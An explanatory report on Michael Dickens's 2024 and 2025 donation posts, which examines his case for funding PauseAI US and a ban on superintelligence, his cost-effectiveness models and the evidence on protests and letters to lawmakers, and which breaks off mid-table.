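# Michael Dickens's "Where I Am Donating in 2025": choosing among AI safety advocacy and policy organisations

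## What did Michael Dickens fund in 2025, and what had changed since 2024?

In November 2025 Michael Dickens, an individual donor and essayist, announced that he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a small nonprofit that organises protests and letters to Congress in favour of halting work on more capable AI systems. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) said he wanted to raise the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until somebody has proved it safe. In a much longer post in November 2024, he had reviewed 28 organisations and assigned most of his money to PauseAI US.

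Dickens writes on his own website and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a donation can do the most good. He studied computer science and took three university classes in AI, and in both 2024 and 2025 he wrote that he was not qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations. He evaluated them anyway because he could not find a grantmaker whose judgement he trusted enough to follow.

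### Terms

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Dickens ranks AI first among these risks, ahead of engineered pandemics and nuclear war. His biggest worry about AI is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. P(doom) informally means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

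Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem already receives. It matters to donors because early money in a field usually does more good than later money. Dickens uses the rough rule that the good done by an extra dollar may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested. By that rule, if two problems are equally important and tractable, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the one with a tenth of the funding. Much of his case for small, unpopular groups rests on this reasoning. So does his preference for advocacy (trying to get policies adopted by persuading lawmakers or the public) over research into which policies or technical methods are good.

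American tax law then limits where the money can go. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit are tax-deductible, but the organisation can do only limited lobbying and may take no part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay on the Forum, gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million, for whom a $1 million gift to a 501(c)(3) costs about $659,000 after federal tax, the same as giving $659,000 to a 501(c)(4). Dickens cannot choose between the two for most of his charitable money because it is in a donor-advised fund, an account of money already given to charity. Donors can recommend grants from such a fund to tax-exempt charities but not to political groups.

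### Before 2024

For more than a decade, Dickens believed that existential risk was a serious concern but gave nothing directly to reducing it. In a 2015 essay on choosing a cause, he ranked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he credits with being the first to recognise the alignment problem, as his second choice. He hesitated to fund any AI safety group because an AI that served humans well might still be bad for animals. He gave instead to animal-focused groups that also looked good from a long-term perspective, such as the Sentience Institute, and in later years to research into which global problems deserve priority, including research by the Global Priorities Institute. He described the research donations as paying other people to think about the question so that he did not have to.

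In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) departed from this. He wrote that he had accepted the arguments for prioritising x-risk for years but had let an emotional distaste for the subject override them. He felt this distaste because present-day animal suffering seemed so vast that working on anything else felt irresponsible, and because people who prioritised x-risk often seemed to ignore it. He now saw a 75% chance that x-risk work was more cost-effective than animal-focused long-term work at equal funding, a 65% chance that it remained so at actual funding levels, and a 70% chance that it should take priority over global priorities research.

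Dickens had really changed one belief. He had once been even more pessimistic about AI policy than about technical research, but by 2024 he put an 80% probability on policy being the more promising of the two. These probabilities are modest for such a large redirection of his giving, and he wondered in a footnote whether he had been reasonable before and was now overweighting AI because he feared that it would kill him.

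### The 2024 ranking and the split

For the 2024 post he listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI policy and spent one to two hours on each, stopping once he found a reason not to donate. Reviews that quick were bound to miss things. Within a day or so of publication a member of MIRI's staff pointed out that the institute did talk to policymakers, contrary to what Dickens had written, and he added a correction without changing the ranking. His five finalists were, in order:

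1. the AI Safety and Governance Fund, to his knowledge a one-man organisation, which planned to buy advertisements to test which messages about AI risk persuade people;
2. PauseAI US;
3. the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation;
4. Palisade Research, which builds demonstrations of what AI systems can do offensively and shows them to policymakers;
5. MIRI, which had turned that year from technical research to arguing for a shutdown of frontier AI development.

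Dickens did not allocate his donations in this order. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund and $5,000 to PauseAI Global, which supports volunteers in other countries and was not among the five. He split the money even though he accepts the standard argument that a small donor should give everything to one charity. According to that argument, a small gift barely changes how well funded a charity is, so the best charity for the first dollar is still the best for the last.

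His first choice was an exception because the fund was tiny. He did not want to supply too large a part of its budget, and he expected it to fall down his list quickly once it had more money, so the standard argument's premise did not hold. The PauseAI Global gift was closer to an accident. He made it before he decided to write the post, when he thought PauseAI Global and PauseAI US were one organisation, but they had separated. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, described it in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* as legally distinct from the other PauseAIs and without any big funders. Dickens wrote that he would have given that $5,000 to PauseAI US as well if he had known of the split.

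### The two years side by side

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of review | 28 organisations, one to two hours each, with a verdict on every one | Top contenders only; his views of the others had mostly not changed |
| Finalists | AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, Center for AI Policy, Palisade, MIRI, in that order | PauseAI US first; Palisade and MIRI still favourites, with no numbered ranking |
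| Planned gifts | $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global, $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund | $40,000 to PauseAI US |
| Non-deductible options | Mixed in with the rest | A separate list of five, with open questions and no verdict |
| A pause in frontier AI | Probably the best political outcome | The same view, a little more confident |
| Peaceful protests | A guess that they work | Fairly confident that they help, after a review of the studies |
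| AI's effect on animals | Set aside as less pressing than x-risk | Possibly as important as misalignment, but no gift |
| Chance of catastrophe from AI | 30% for extinction, given offhand | P(doom) of about 50% |
| Grantmakers | Found none he could defer to | Warier still; trusts the Survival and Flourishing Fund most |

Dickens planned to give the same total in both years, but PauseAI US's share rose from three quarters to all of it. Most of the entries in the right-hand column strengthen a view he already held. He reviewed the research on protests in April 2025 and in September published a report on AI policy and advocacy for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Neither changed his first principles. His increased worry about animals came closest to changing them, and he called it a return to what he had thought between about 2015 and 2020.

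In his 2024 post, Dickens had already mentioned that PauseAI US organised volunteers to write to Congress. He approved of the practice as a neglected one but gave it little weight. In 2025, he wrote that the value of these letter-writing campaigns had not occurred to him the year before, and that they might be the group's most important function.

Dickens also seems to have become more pessimistic about AI, though he did not list this among his changes of mind. In a November 2024 reply to a commenter, he put the chance that AI causes extinction at 75% if humanity "doesn't get its act together" and at 30% overall. Those figures imply at least a 60% chance that humanity does get its act together, because a 40% chance that it doesn't, multiplied by 0.75, already accounts for the full 30%. A year later he put P(doom) at around 50%, saw no plan that looked feasible, and thought that if humanity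 survived, it would be by luck. The comparison is weak, because he had called the earlier numbers off-the-cuff and P(doom) can cover more than extinction, but the 2025 post shows little of the optimism those numbers implied.

The Center for AI Policy, a finalist in 2024, does not appear among the 2025 contenders. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed for donations on the Forum, writing that traditional donors would not fund the organisation's continued work and that it would have to close unless it received new money within 30 days.

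### An unexplained $5,000, and the promised second part

In the 2025 post, Dickens reports having given $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, twice what he had planned in 2024. His public ledger on Manifund, a fundraising platform used by many small AI safety projects, accounts for only $5,050 of that, a $5,000 gift to the fund's message-testing project and an earlier one of $50. He deposited $10,000 just before the larger gift, and the entries add up to an unspent balance of $5,000. He may have given a second $5,000 outside Manifund, or the 2025 post may mistakenly repeat the size of the deposit. The ledger alone does not settle this, since Manifund was plainly not his only channel; it records just $5,000 to PauseAI US, against the $30,000 he had planned. On the day the 2025 post appeared, he corrected his description of the fund but left the $10,000 figure unchanged, which is slight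 evidence for a second gift.

Dickens also had not decided whether to give to groups that his donor-advised fund could not support. He called the 2025 post "Part 1" in its text because he saw a good chance of giving to a non-deductible recipient before the end of the year, and he promised a follow-up if he did. He had begun to look at these options seriously only in late September, and a month later he still had too many unanswered questions to reach a view. He was considering the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, Encode, and the congressional campaigns of two state legislators, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. His tentative favourite was ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain and the United States against the development of superintelligence.

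It is unclear whether he gave to any of them. The best evidence is a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research* by someone the essay's author addresses as Michael. He names ControlAI as his favourite lobbying group and says he contacted it and learned that it accepted no gifts below $100,000. The commenter is very probably Dickens, because the opinions match his and a comment under the essay dated 29 April 2026 links to *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. The minimum is two and a half times his entire planned gift to PauseAI US, so he probably could not give to ControlAI, his preferred option. That leaves the other four, about which he had expressed more doubts.

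Dickens published "Where I Am Donating in 2026" in his email newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, on 17 November 2026. He began by saying that he had not wanted to spend 200 hours on the decision, as he had the year before. Those 200 hours went into the shorter of his two earlier posts; the 2024 reviews, at one to two hours each, took about 28 to 56 hours in total. He had also been reconsidering related questions in the newsletter. In August he wrote that he still favoured a pause. In September he argued that people would probably lift a pause too early, with fatal results, and in October he discussed whether AI safety donors should give now or save their money for later.

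### Influence on other donors

The clearest evidence that Dickens's two posts influenced anyone else's donations is a comment Jens Aslaug left under his post on 29 November 2025. Aslaug wrote that the posts, especially the 2024 one, had inspired a large part of his own giving. He had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year and sent 70% of it to AI policy organisations. That is about $21,000, or half of what Dickens was planning to give. Aslaug was not sure where the money would have gone otherwise.

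Other readers reported weaker effects. Sarah Cheng wrote in December 2024 that she had returned to the 2024 post several times while deciding on her own end-of-year donations, and she chose it for the Forum's curated selection, which made it more visible. Greg Colbourn had recently given significant sums to both PauseAI groups, but he described the post as a good statement of views he already held. Zach Stein-Perlman said the ranking was negatively correlated with his own beliefs but would still push him to examine the organisations for himself. Those who comment on a donor's post mostly take that donor seriously already, so these few replies are weak evidence about readers in general. The one sum that can be traced to Dickens's influence went mainly to Palisade, his fourth choice in 2024, and not to PauseAI US.

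## Why did he favour campaigning for a ban on superintelligence?

Dickens came to favour a ban largely by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, doubts that researchers will learn to control it in time, and doubts that mild regulation would be enough if they fail. That leaves stopping companies from building superintelligence, and he would rather fund campaigning for that than anything else he knows of.

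### The steps of the argument

Dickens is most confident in ranking AI above other existential risks. In 2024 he was 95% confident that AI ranked above engineered pandemics and 85% confident that it ranked above nuclear war.

He claims no expertise in alignment research and acknowledges that some researchers think a solution is fairly close. For about a decade, he had weakly believed that researchers would not solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, but hoped that the work would grow as the danger became obvious. By 2024 he had given up that hope. He could still hope that human-level AI is much harder to build than it looks, or that alignment is surprisingly easy, but donations cannot make either true. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, compares AI development unfavourably with the Apollo programme and estimates that making AI more capable gets about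 100 times as much investment as aligning it.

Policy looked better to Dickens because it had much less money and had nearly worked. SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In his report for Rethink Priorities, Dickens took this as a sign that a win is not far off. But SB 1047 was far milder than what he wants, so how close it came to becoming law is little evidence that a global ban is achievable soon.

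Dickens prefers a ban to milder rules because nobody knows how to write milder rules that would prevent extinction. He argued in 2024 that a perfectly targeted regulation would legalise aligned AI and outlaw unaligned AI, but that the less people know about alignment, the less likely they are to distinguish the two correctly. A ban doesn't require them to make that distinction, but it has to be global because a misaligned system is dangerous wherever somebody builds it. In 2025 he admitted that he had no idea how to bring about a global ban. As intermediate steps, he suggested raising public concern about extinction and passing national or regional rules, above all in the United States and China, that might make a treaty easier to negotiate.

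A ban would also give people more time to work on problems other than misalignment, such as the misuse of powerful AI, the possible suffering of AI systems, and a gradual loss of human control. Dickens sees little point in working on these problems now if advanced AI can help solve them, and little hope of solving them before it arrives if it can't. Delay would help with all of them, which is largely why his confidence in a pause grew between 2024 and 2025.

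Dickens agrees with critics that a pause is infeasible, but he doesn't expect moderate regulation or alignment research to work either. He puts P(doom) near 50% and thinks survival would depend on luck: ordinary alignment methods might turn out to be good enough, superintelligence might be decades away, or a frightening incident might make world leaders take the risk seriously. He calls campaigning for a pause the least bad plan, though he says he has no strong argument for ranking it first. "It just seems true to me," he wrote. He favours it mostly because he thinks the other plans are worse than people suppose.

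He still supports weaker rules, because he may be wrong that they can't prevent extinction and because some would make a later ban easier. Protecting whistleblowers would expose dangerous behaviour at AI companies. Monitoring large computing facilities would help governments shut systems down, and restricting chip exports would help them regulate how people use the chips.

If every plan will probably fail, though, a donor still needs to know which one an extra dollar helps most. Pessimism about the alternatives does not show that. Dickens had tried to quantify the effect of extra funding in 2024.

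### The model of research against policy

Dickens built the model after he had decided to fund policy work. He wrote that if its results had conflicted with his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if he couldn't find a reasonable way to make the model fit them. The model therefore illustrates his reasoning but adds little independent support for his conclusion.

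The model treats a donation to alignment research like a vote, which changes an election only if it breaks a tie. Solving alignment will cost some unknown amount, and an extra donation changes the outcome only if it carries the world's total spending past that amount. Dickens guessed a median cost of perhaps $100 billion and spending of about $1 billion, leaving out research that he considers safety work in name only.

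Dickens noted that the chance of changing the outcome would be extremely small if his uncertainty followed ordinary bell curves. He instead used a log-normal distribution for the cost of alignment, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so costs many times above or below the median remain plausible. He assigned a 25% chance that alignment costs less than $1 billion and a 25% chance that it costs more than $1 trillion.

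With these inputs, which he called made up, a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention was close to 50/50.

A simplified case shows how the tipping chance behaves. Fix spending S at $1 billion and add a donation d of $1 million. Let σ be the spread of the natural logarithm of the cost, and let z be the distance between spending and the median cost on the log scale, measured in units of σ. The chance that the donation tips the outcome is then approximately

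(d / S) × φ(z) / σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

| | Quartiles at $1 billion and $1 trillion | Quartiles at $10 billion and $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $32 billion | $100 billion |
| Spread σ | 5.12 | 3.41 |
| Chance that $1 billion is enough | 25% | 9% |
| Chance that another $1 million tips the outcome | 6 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |

Raising the lower quartile to $10 billion cuts the tipping chance by only about a quarter. If nothing else changed, policy's advantage would rise from three times to about four times. Dickens reports that the same change reduces the value of research spending to nearly zero, but he doesn't explain why in his post. His model also lets spending vary, but averaging over different levels of spending should not cause such a large drop.

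There are at least two possible explanations. The model may read the two dollar figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of quartiles, but that would cut the tipping chance only about 39-fold, not enough to take the ratio from three to 1,000. There may also be a numerical fault, since a simulation that draws costs at random will seldom land in a window only $1 million wide and may return zero when the true chance is merely small. In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens (2026) writes that he had tried to model the tipping chance explicitly but it "made the math weird", so he gave every dollar proportional credit instead. That was a different model, but his difficulty with it makes a numerical fault in the earlier one more plausible. Until somebody reruns the 2024 code, the figure of 1,000 deserves little weight.

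The narrower range also fits his stated beliefs better than the default, since its median is exactly the $100 billion he guessed. So his own best guess about the cost would make additional alignment research nearly worthless, while the simplified case gives it almost the same value as before. The post lists no inputs for the policy side, although the ratio depends on them just as much. The threefold advantage is best read as a rough statement of what he already believed.

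### The report for Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad review of AI safety and governance that would find neglected projects. Dickens narrowed it to two fields he thought he could assess, advocacy about extinction risk and making advanced AI go well for animals, and spent three months on it. The report covers 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organisations. He picked out four projects, in no particular order:

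- talking to policymakers about extinction risk from AI;
- writing legislation to reduce that risk;
- persuading companies to train their language models to be more considerate of animals;
- developing or evaluating plans to improve animal welfare after AI has transformed society.

A donor who did not accept Dickens's case for a ban and wanted only stricter safety testing could still fund the same lobbying and legal drafting. Dickens wrote that legislators are more likely to sponsor a bill if somebody gives them a finished draft.

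He favoured advocacy over policy research partly because of timing. Ideally, he wrote, a field would spend 10 to 20 years working towards a consensus on how to govern AI and then campaign for it. But he put the chance of transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) arriving within five years at between 25% and 75%, and if it came that soon, there would be no time for that process. He admitted that advocacy can backfire, and that some people he respects think it does so by default, though he didn't understand why they think so.

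The rest of his preference rests on how funding is split between advocacy and research, and the figures for that are rough. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites quick estimates that implementation, meaning advocacy and communication, gets less than 10% as much funding as technical and policy research combined. In the body of the report, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the split. He cites Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to estimate that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe was counting people rather than dollars, and as head of the Center for AI Policy, which was short of money, he had some reason to look for an imbalance.

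No careful count seems to have replaced these estimates. They agree in direction but measure different things, and the size of the ratio matters. Under Dickens's rule that a dollar's value falls in proportion to existing funding, a ratio of ten to one makes a much stronger case than three to one. The rule also leaves out spending by opponents, and Dickens says that AI companies spend most of their policy money fighting safety regulation. More opposition spending could make a donation to advocates either more urgent or futile.

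### Whether animals should have come first

The report also made Dickens doubt whether extinction risk was the best target. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes will be good for animals. That leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome, yet work on preventing it gets less than 5% as much money as AI safety, according to the executive summary. By Dickens's rule about existing funding, the next dollar should do more good if spent on that work.

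The case for animal-focused AI work is weaker the less likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety has $100 in funding and animal-focused AI work has $5, and that the bad outcomes they address are equally bad and equally preventable. If misalignment has a 50% chance and the animal problem arises in a fifth of the remaining cases, the animal problem has a 10% chance overall. Dividing each probability by its funding gives 0.5 percentage points per dollar for AI safety and 2 for animals, a fourfold advantage for animals. But if people have only a 12% chance of solving alignment, the figure in Dickens's March 2026 model, the chance of misalignment rises to 88% and that of the animal problem falls to 2.4%, which makes AI safety nearly twice as good per dollar.

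Dickens had a different reason for staying with extinction risk. He was comparing animal work with the advocacy he wanted to fund, rather than with AI safety as a whole, and that advocacy was perhaps as neglected as the animal work. If it also receives $5 in the 50% example, and can do as much about misalignment as the rest of the field, it scores 10 points per dollar, compared with 2 for animals. He added that a successful pause would also give people more time to work on animals.

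Dickens tested the argument more fully in a March 2026 model. He assumed that making AI good for animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper than solving alignment in general, and that early spending attracts more money to the field. In the model, a dollar spent on the animal problem made 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, after allowing for the chance that the work would prove useless. Counting only benefits to animals, it did 2.7 times as much good.

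Both uncertainty ranges ran from well below one to above five. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance that aligned AI is good for animals from 80% to 70%, and going back to 80% would cut the 1.7 ratio to about 1.1. Removing just the assumption about attracting money reversed the 2.7 ratio and put alignment ahead by 1.5 to one.

Dickens already ranked advocacy above alignment research, so he concluded that pause advocacy beats the animal work "by the transitive property". This holds only if advocacy beats alignment research by more than the animal work does. His 2024 model put policy ahead of alignment research by a factor of about three, close to the animal work's 2.7, so the conclusion is uncertain.

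### Reform from inside

In 2024, Dickens was 80% confident that an extra donation does more good by funding work against AI companies than work with them. He thought that insiders tend to accumulate influence without ever using it, and he listed disappointing examples, most of them at OpenAI. The company promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research, but the leaders of its alignment team later complained that they never got it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave OpenAI $30 million for a board seat. The board later dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned and the safety-minded directors lost their seats.

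Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in a comment on Dickens's post that this list contained only failures. He thought people who gained power within a system were responsible for a significant share of all the good things that have ever happened. Abraham Lincoln ended slavery as head of a government that had enforced it, and Jimmy Carter, in Alexander's telling, won the governorship of Georgia on the racist vote and then turned against segregation. Alexander questioned whether safety-minded founders had made things worse by starting AI companies. Without them, advanced AI might be one to five years further off, but the leading companies might have no interest in alignment, and safety advocates might have wasted the extra years.

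Alexander worried most about losing AI companies' goodwill, because the outcome may depend on how much alignment work they do once AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. He imagined Altman and his executives deciding whether to assign 10% or 20% of their copies of GPT-6, then a future model, to alignment research. If they had come to associate alignment with a hostile political camp, they might choose the lower figure, and five bills like SB 1047 might not make up for that loss. Alexander was undecided, but he leaned towards activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it loses, and towards preparing a pause campaign for the period of rapid progress, when the danger would be easier to see.

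Dickens accepted the historical point and said it had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty", but he argued that the scenario about goodwill works only if alignment is fairly easy, progress is gradual, and executives are open to persuasion. Alexander agreed that he was assuming about a year of gradual progress, but he thought persuasion was the easy part, since the companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about their budgets. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, pointed out that many safety-minded employees had left OpenAI, which is odd if staying there is so valuable.

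The objection depends on how executives respond to outside pressure, and neither man produced evidence of that. If protests make companies less willing to spend on safety, some of Dickens's donations may do harm. His concession did not change where he planned to give in 2025.

### The cost of delay

Delaying AI also delays its benefits, including medical advances that could save people alive today. Dickens thinks this matters only to people who put P(doom) below about 0.1% or give little weight to future generations, because getting AI early benefits the present generation, while extinction harms every later one.

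He applied the same reasoning to the argument that humanity loses reachable space with every year it waits. If civilisation could expand at a constant speed for a billion years, the volume it reached would grow with the cube of time, so waiting a century would reduce the total by about 0.00003%. Even a 0.001% chance of extinction would be a larger expected loss.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, replied that this assumes a future without humans is worthless. If misaligned AIs would be conscious and build a flourishing civilisation of their own, and if it makes no moral difference whether minds are biological or digital, then the long-run future is about equally good with or without humans. The choice is then between people dying because of misaligned AI and people dying of old age while they wait for safe AI, and a utilitarian has no strong reason to prefer waiting.

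Dickens called this the best argument he had considered, but answered that a misaligned AI would more likely fill the universe with something that has no experiences, or none that are reliably good. Animals evolved happiness because it was useful, and he saw no reason to expect it in systems that did not evolve. Barnett thought there was little support for the idea that AIs would have a single abstract goal. He expected them to have mixed goals, as people do, and thought training by reward might produce something like animal motivation. Dickens admitted he had not scrutinised his own view much, because it was the standard one among AI safety advocates.

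Barnett's argument holds only if AIs are conscious and their civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as ours, or better. If it were worth 99% as much, a 50% chance of misalignment would still reduce the future's expected value by 0.5%, thousands of times the loss from a century's delay in Dickens's calculation. But Barnett also doubted that humans would create a utopia, and if an AI civilisation is as likely to be better as worse, the case for delay is much weaker for a utilitarian. Someone who particularly values humanity's survival would still have reason to wait.

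### Pausing now or later

Some people accept that a pause is necessary but want to wait for human-level AI, because they think earlier systems are not catastrophically dangerous and more capable ones could help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) replied that companies would then have far more money at stake and would lobby harder to continue. He added that AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. It might also let somebody in a garage do work that once took a team of PhDs, which would make a ban much harder to enforce.

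He acknowledged one strong counterargument, that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger may create enough support for a pause to outweigh the money. He also noted that by the time campaigners win political support, "as soon as possible" may already mean human-level AI.

Opponents fear that a pause would come too early. If nothing terrible happened, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a second one when they needed it. A pause in one country could also let its rivals catch up. Dickens acknowledged this problem in his 2025 report without answering it at length, and took it as a reason to prefer a global agreement. In its coverage of Anthropic's 2026 call for a coordinated pause, the news digest Improve the News also reports the objection that defences against misuse require hands-on experience with AI.

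A pause on building more capable models would still allow people to study existing ones. In 2024 Dickens proposed that companies stop, learn all they can about alignment from their current models, publish a plan for using a stronger model safely, and resume only if outside researchers strongly agreed that the plan was reasonable. This answers fairly well the objection that researchers need experience with real models. It is a weaker answer to the worry about pausing too early, because a long halt without a visible disaster could erode public support even if the halt had prevented one.

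## What evidence did he have that protests and letters to lawmakers work?

A donor can waste money on campaigns that change nothing, even if campaigning is a better bet than alignment research. In 2025 Dickens looked for evidence on the two kinds of campaigning that PauseAI US does, protests and letters to lawmakers. He found some fairly good studies of both, but they covered campaigns very different from one for a global ban on superintelligence.

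### Protests and rain

It is hard to tell whether protests work, because people tend to protest about causes that are already gaining support. If a party gains votes in towns where its supporters marched, the march may have won those votes, or enthusiasm for the party may have led to both the march and the gain. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, therefore ignored ordinary observational studies and looked for natural experiments, finding five in which where people protested depended on something close to chance.

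Most of these studies rely on rain, which keeps some protesters at home. Researchers compare counties that were unusually wet on the day of a nationwide protest with counties that weren't. They measure rain against what is normal for that place and date, so that they aren't comparing rainy regions with dry ones. If the drier counties later move further towards the protesters' side, the protest is the likely reason.

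Rain might still affect votes in some other way, and neighbouring counties share weather, so thousands of counties provide less evidence than they seem to. A placebo test helps with both problems by repeating the analysis with rain from days when nobody protested, which should show no effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013) reports this test for the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, where conservatives protested against taxes and government spending. Rain on the day of the rallies had a larger cumulative effect than rain on any of the placebo dates between 1980 and 2008.

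| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect | Dickens's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 points | Included in his average |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.48 points | Included, with some wariness |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Share of people wanting more environmental spending | +0.9 points, possibly chance | Included |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 points | Left out after failed placebo tests |
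| Violent protests of the 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters | −5.56 points | Kept apart from peaceful protests |

The Black Lives Matter study tested nine placebo periods, and rain predicted the election result in six of them. In one, a month before the protests began, the effect was nearly as large as the effect during the protests. Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, so that study used a mixture of weather measures chosen by an algorithm, and Dickens worried that the added complexity could hide mistakes. He was most impressed by the Earth Day study, in which rain on 22 April 1970, and on no other day, predicted the rate of birth defects a decade later. The proposed explanation is that demonstrations built support for controlling pollution. His average excludes this result because no other study measured anything similar.

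Dickens found an average gain of 1.59 points across the three peaceful protests he trusted. To allow for unpublished failures, he added a hypothetical study for each real one, with the same precision but no effect. This halved the gain to 0.8 points, which was only just statistically significant. He also estimated from the Tea Party and Women's March studies that each protester was worth about 12 votes, or about six after the same correction. Keeping the Black Lives Matter study would have raised the average gain slightly, to 1.71 points, but lowered the votes per protester to about eight.

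Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. He hadn't fixed his method in advance, and he listed the changes he made to it. He was 90% confident that peaceful protests work in at least some settings, but only about 75% confident in his own averages. The difference came from weaker evidence, including experiments in which people read news articles about protests.

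### Small protests, and disruptive ones

All the protests in these studies were large, nationwide and American, with fairly mainstream aims. Dickens said that a protest for something more radical might backfire. PauseAI US's protests are also small. He suspects that small protests help too, but he agreed with a commenter that there is very little evidence about them.

In a footnote to his 2025 donation post, Dickens wrote that most of the expected value of protests comes from a small chance that they grow a lot, either through their own momentum or because a frightening incident suddenly makes many more people worry about AI. The rain studies are evidence of what a large protest could achieve, but not of how likely the protests are to grow that large, and he did not estimate that probability. He had seen no big visible effects from pause protests over the previous year. He had expected this,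 but still counted it as weak evidence against them.

*Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, credits them with bringing about a de facto European moratorium in the late 1990s. It also finds that AI protests have received a lot of media coverage for their size. But one successful movement is weak evidence about the odds of success, since many small protest groups stay small and nobody writes case studies of them.

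Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and is spending Dickens's donation, commented on his review that the studies would not have changed her mind much whatever they had found. She sees protests as a way to show commitment and build a movement, even when few people come. Her view is compatible with Dickens's argument about growth, but it also means she would have organised protests with or without his evidence.

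Disruptive protests, such as blockades, are harder to judge. Dickens returned to them in *Do Disruptive or Violent Protests Work?* and found the evidence mixed, which left him as unsure as before. Ozden's *How effective are protests?* describes experiments in which people who learned of extreme but non-violent actions, such as breaking into an animal-testing facility, became less supportive of the cause. But such actions also attract more media coverage, which may bring in other supporters. Polling on disruptive climate protests in Britain found no loss of support.

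The evidence against violence is stronger, because the rain study of the 1960s found a large backlash. A peaceful group could also face a backlash if the public associates it with somebody else's violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI condemned an attack in 2026 and "unequivocally" rejected all violence, intimidation and harassment.

### Two trials with state legislators

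There are randomised trials of letters and calls to lawmakers, but no one has managed to run one for protests. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran both the letter and the call trials.

In New Hampshire he worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education advocacy group 50CAN, he randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked its supporters to email only one group. The emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes.

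*Writing Your Representatives*, Dickens's post on messaging campaigns, gives the effect as 20 percentage points in its text and table but 12 in a footnote. The footnote is almost certainly a slip, because 12 points is the Michigan result. Still, the true effect could easily be much smaller than 20 points. If the two groups had 60 legislators each and opinion was fairly evenly divided, a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

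The Michigan trial covered all 148 state legislators and a 2011 bill requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). The firm immediately connected those who agreed. Each legislator was meant to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls.

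*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) found that being targeted for calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Calls beyond the number assigned to the smallest group made no detectable difference. Little other campaigning on the issue competed with the calls, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights.

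Bergan had expected phone calls to do better than emails. His conclusion to the New Hampshire paper, reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), mentions polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls. But calls in Michigan had a smaller effect than emails in New Hampshire, even though there were at least seven times as many contacts per legislator. The two trials covered different states, bills and years, so comparing them can't establish which method is better.

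### From a letter to a law

Dickens used the trials to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. His outline multiplies the percentage change in votes per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point change in votes changes the outcome. He took that chance from congressional voting records. He assumed smaller effects than the trials had found.

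One step in the outline seems to be inverted. In Michigan, 12 points from 22 calls is about 0.55 points per call, but each call goes to only one of 148 legislators, so it moves the legislature as a whole by 0.55 divided by 148, or about 0.004 points. His published results make sense only if the model divides this way. He concluded that changing an outcome in Michigan takes about 17,000 messages. That fits the trial's effect if a one-point change in votes would reverse about 1.6% of outcomes. With the smaller effects he actually assumed, that percentage would have to be higher.

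To apply the Michigan figure to Congress, Dickens scaled the number of messages by population and then doubled it, because members of Congress get more messages per constituent and more pressure from other sources.

| | Messages to change one outcome (median) | Cost (median) | Cost (mean) | 90% range for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
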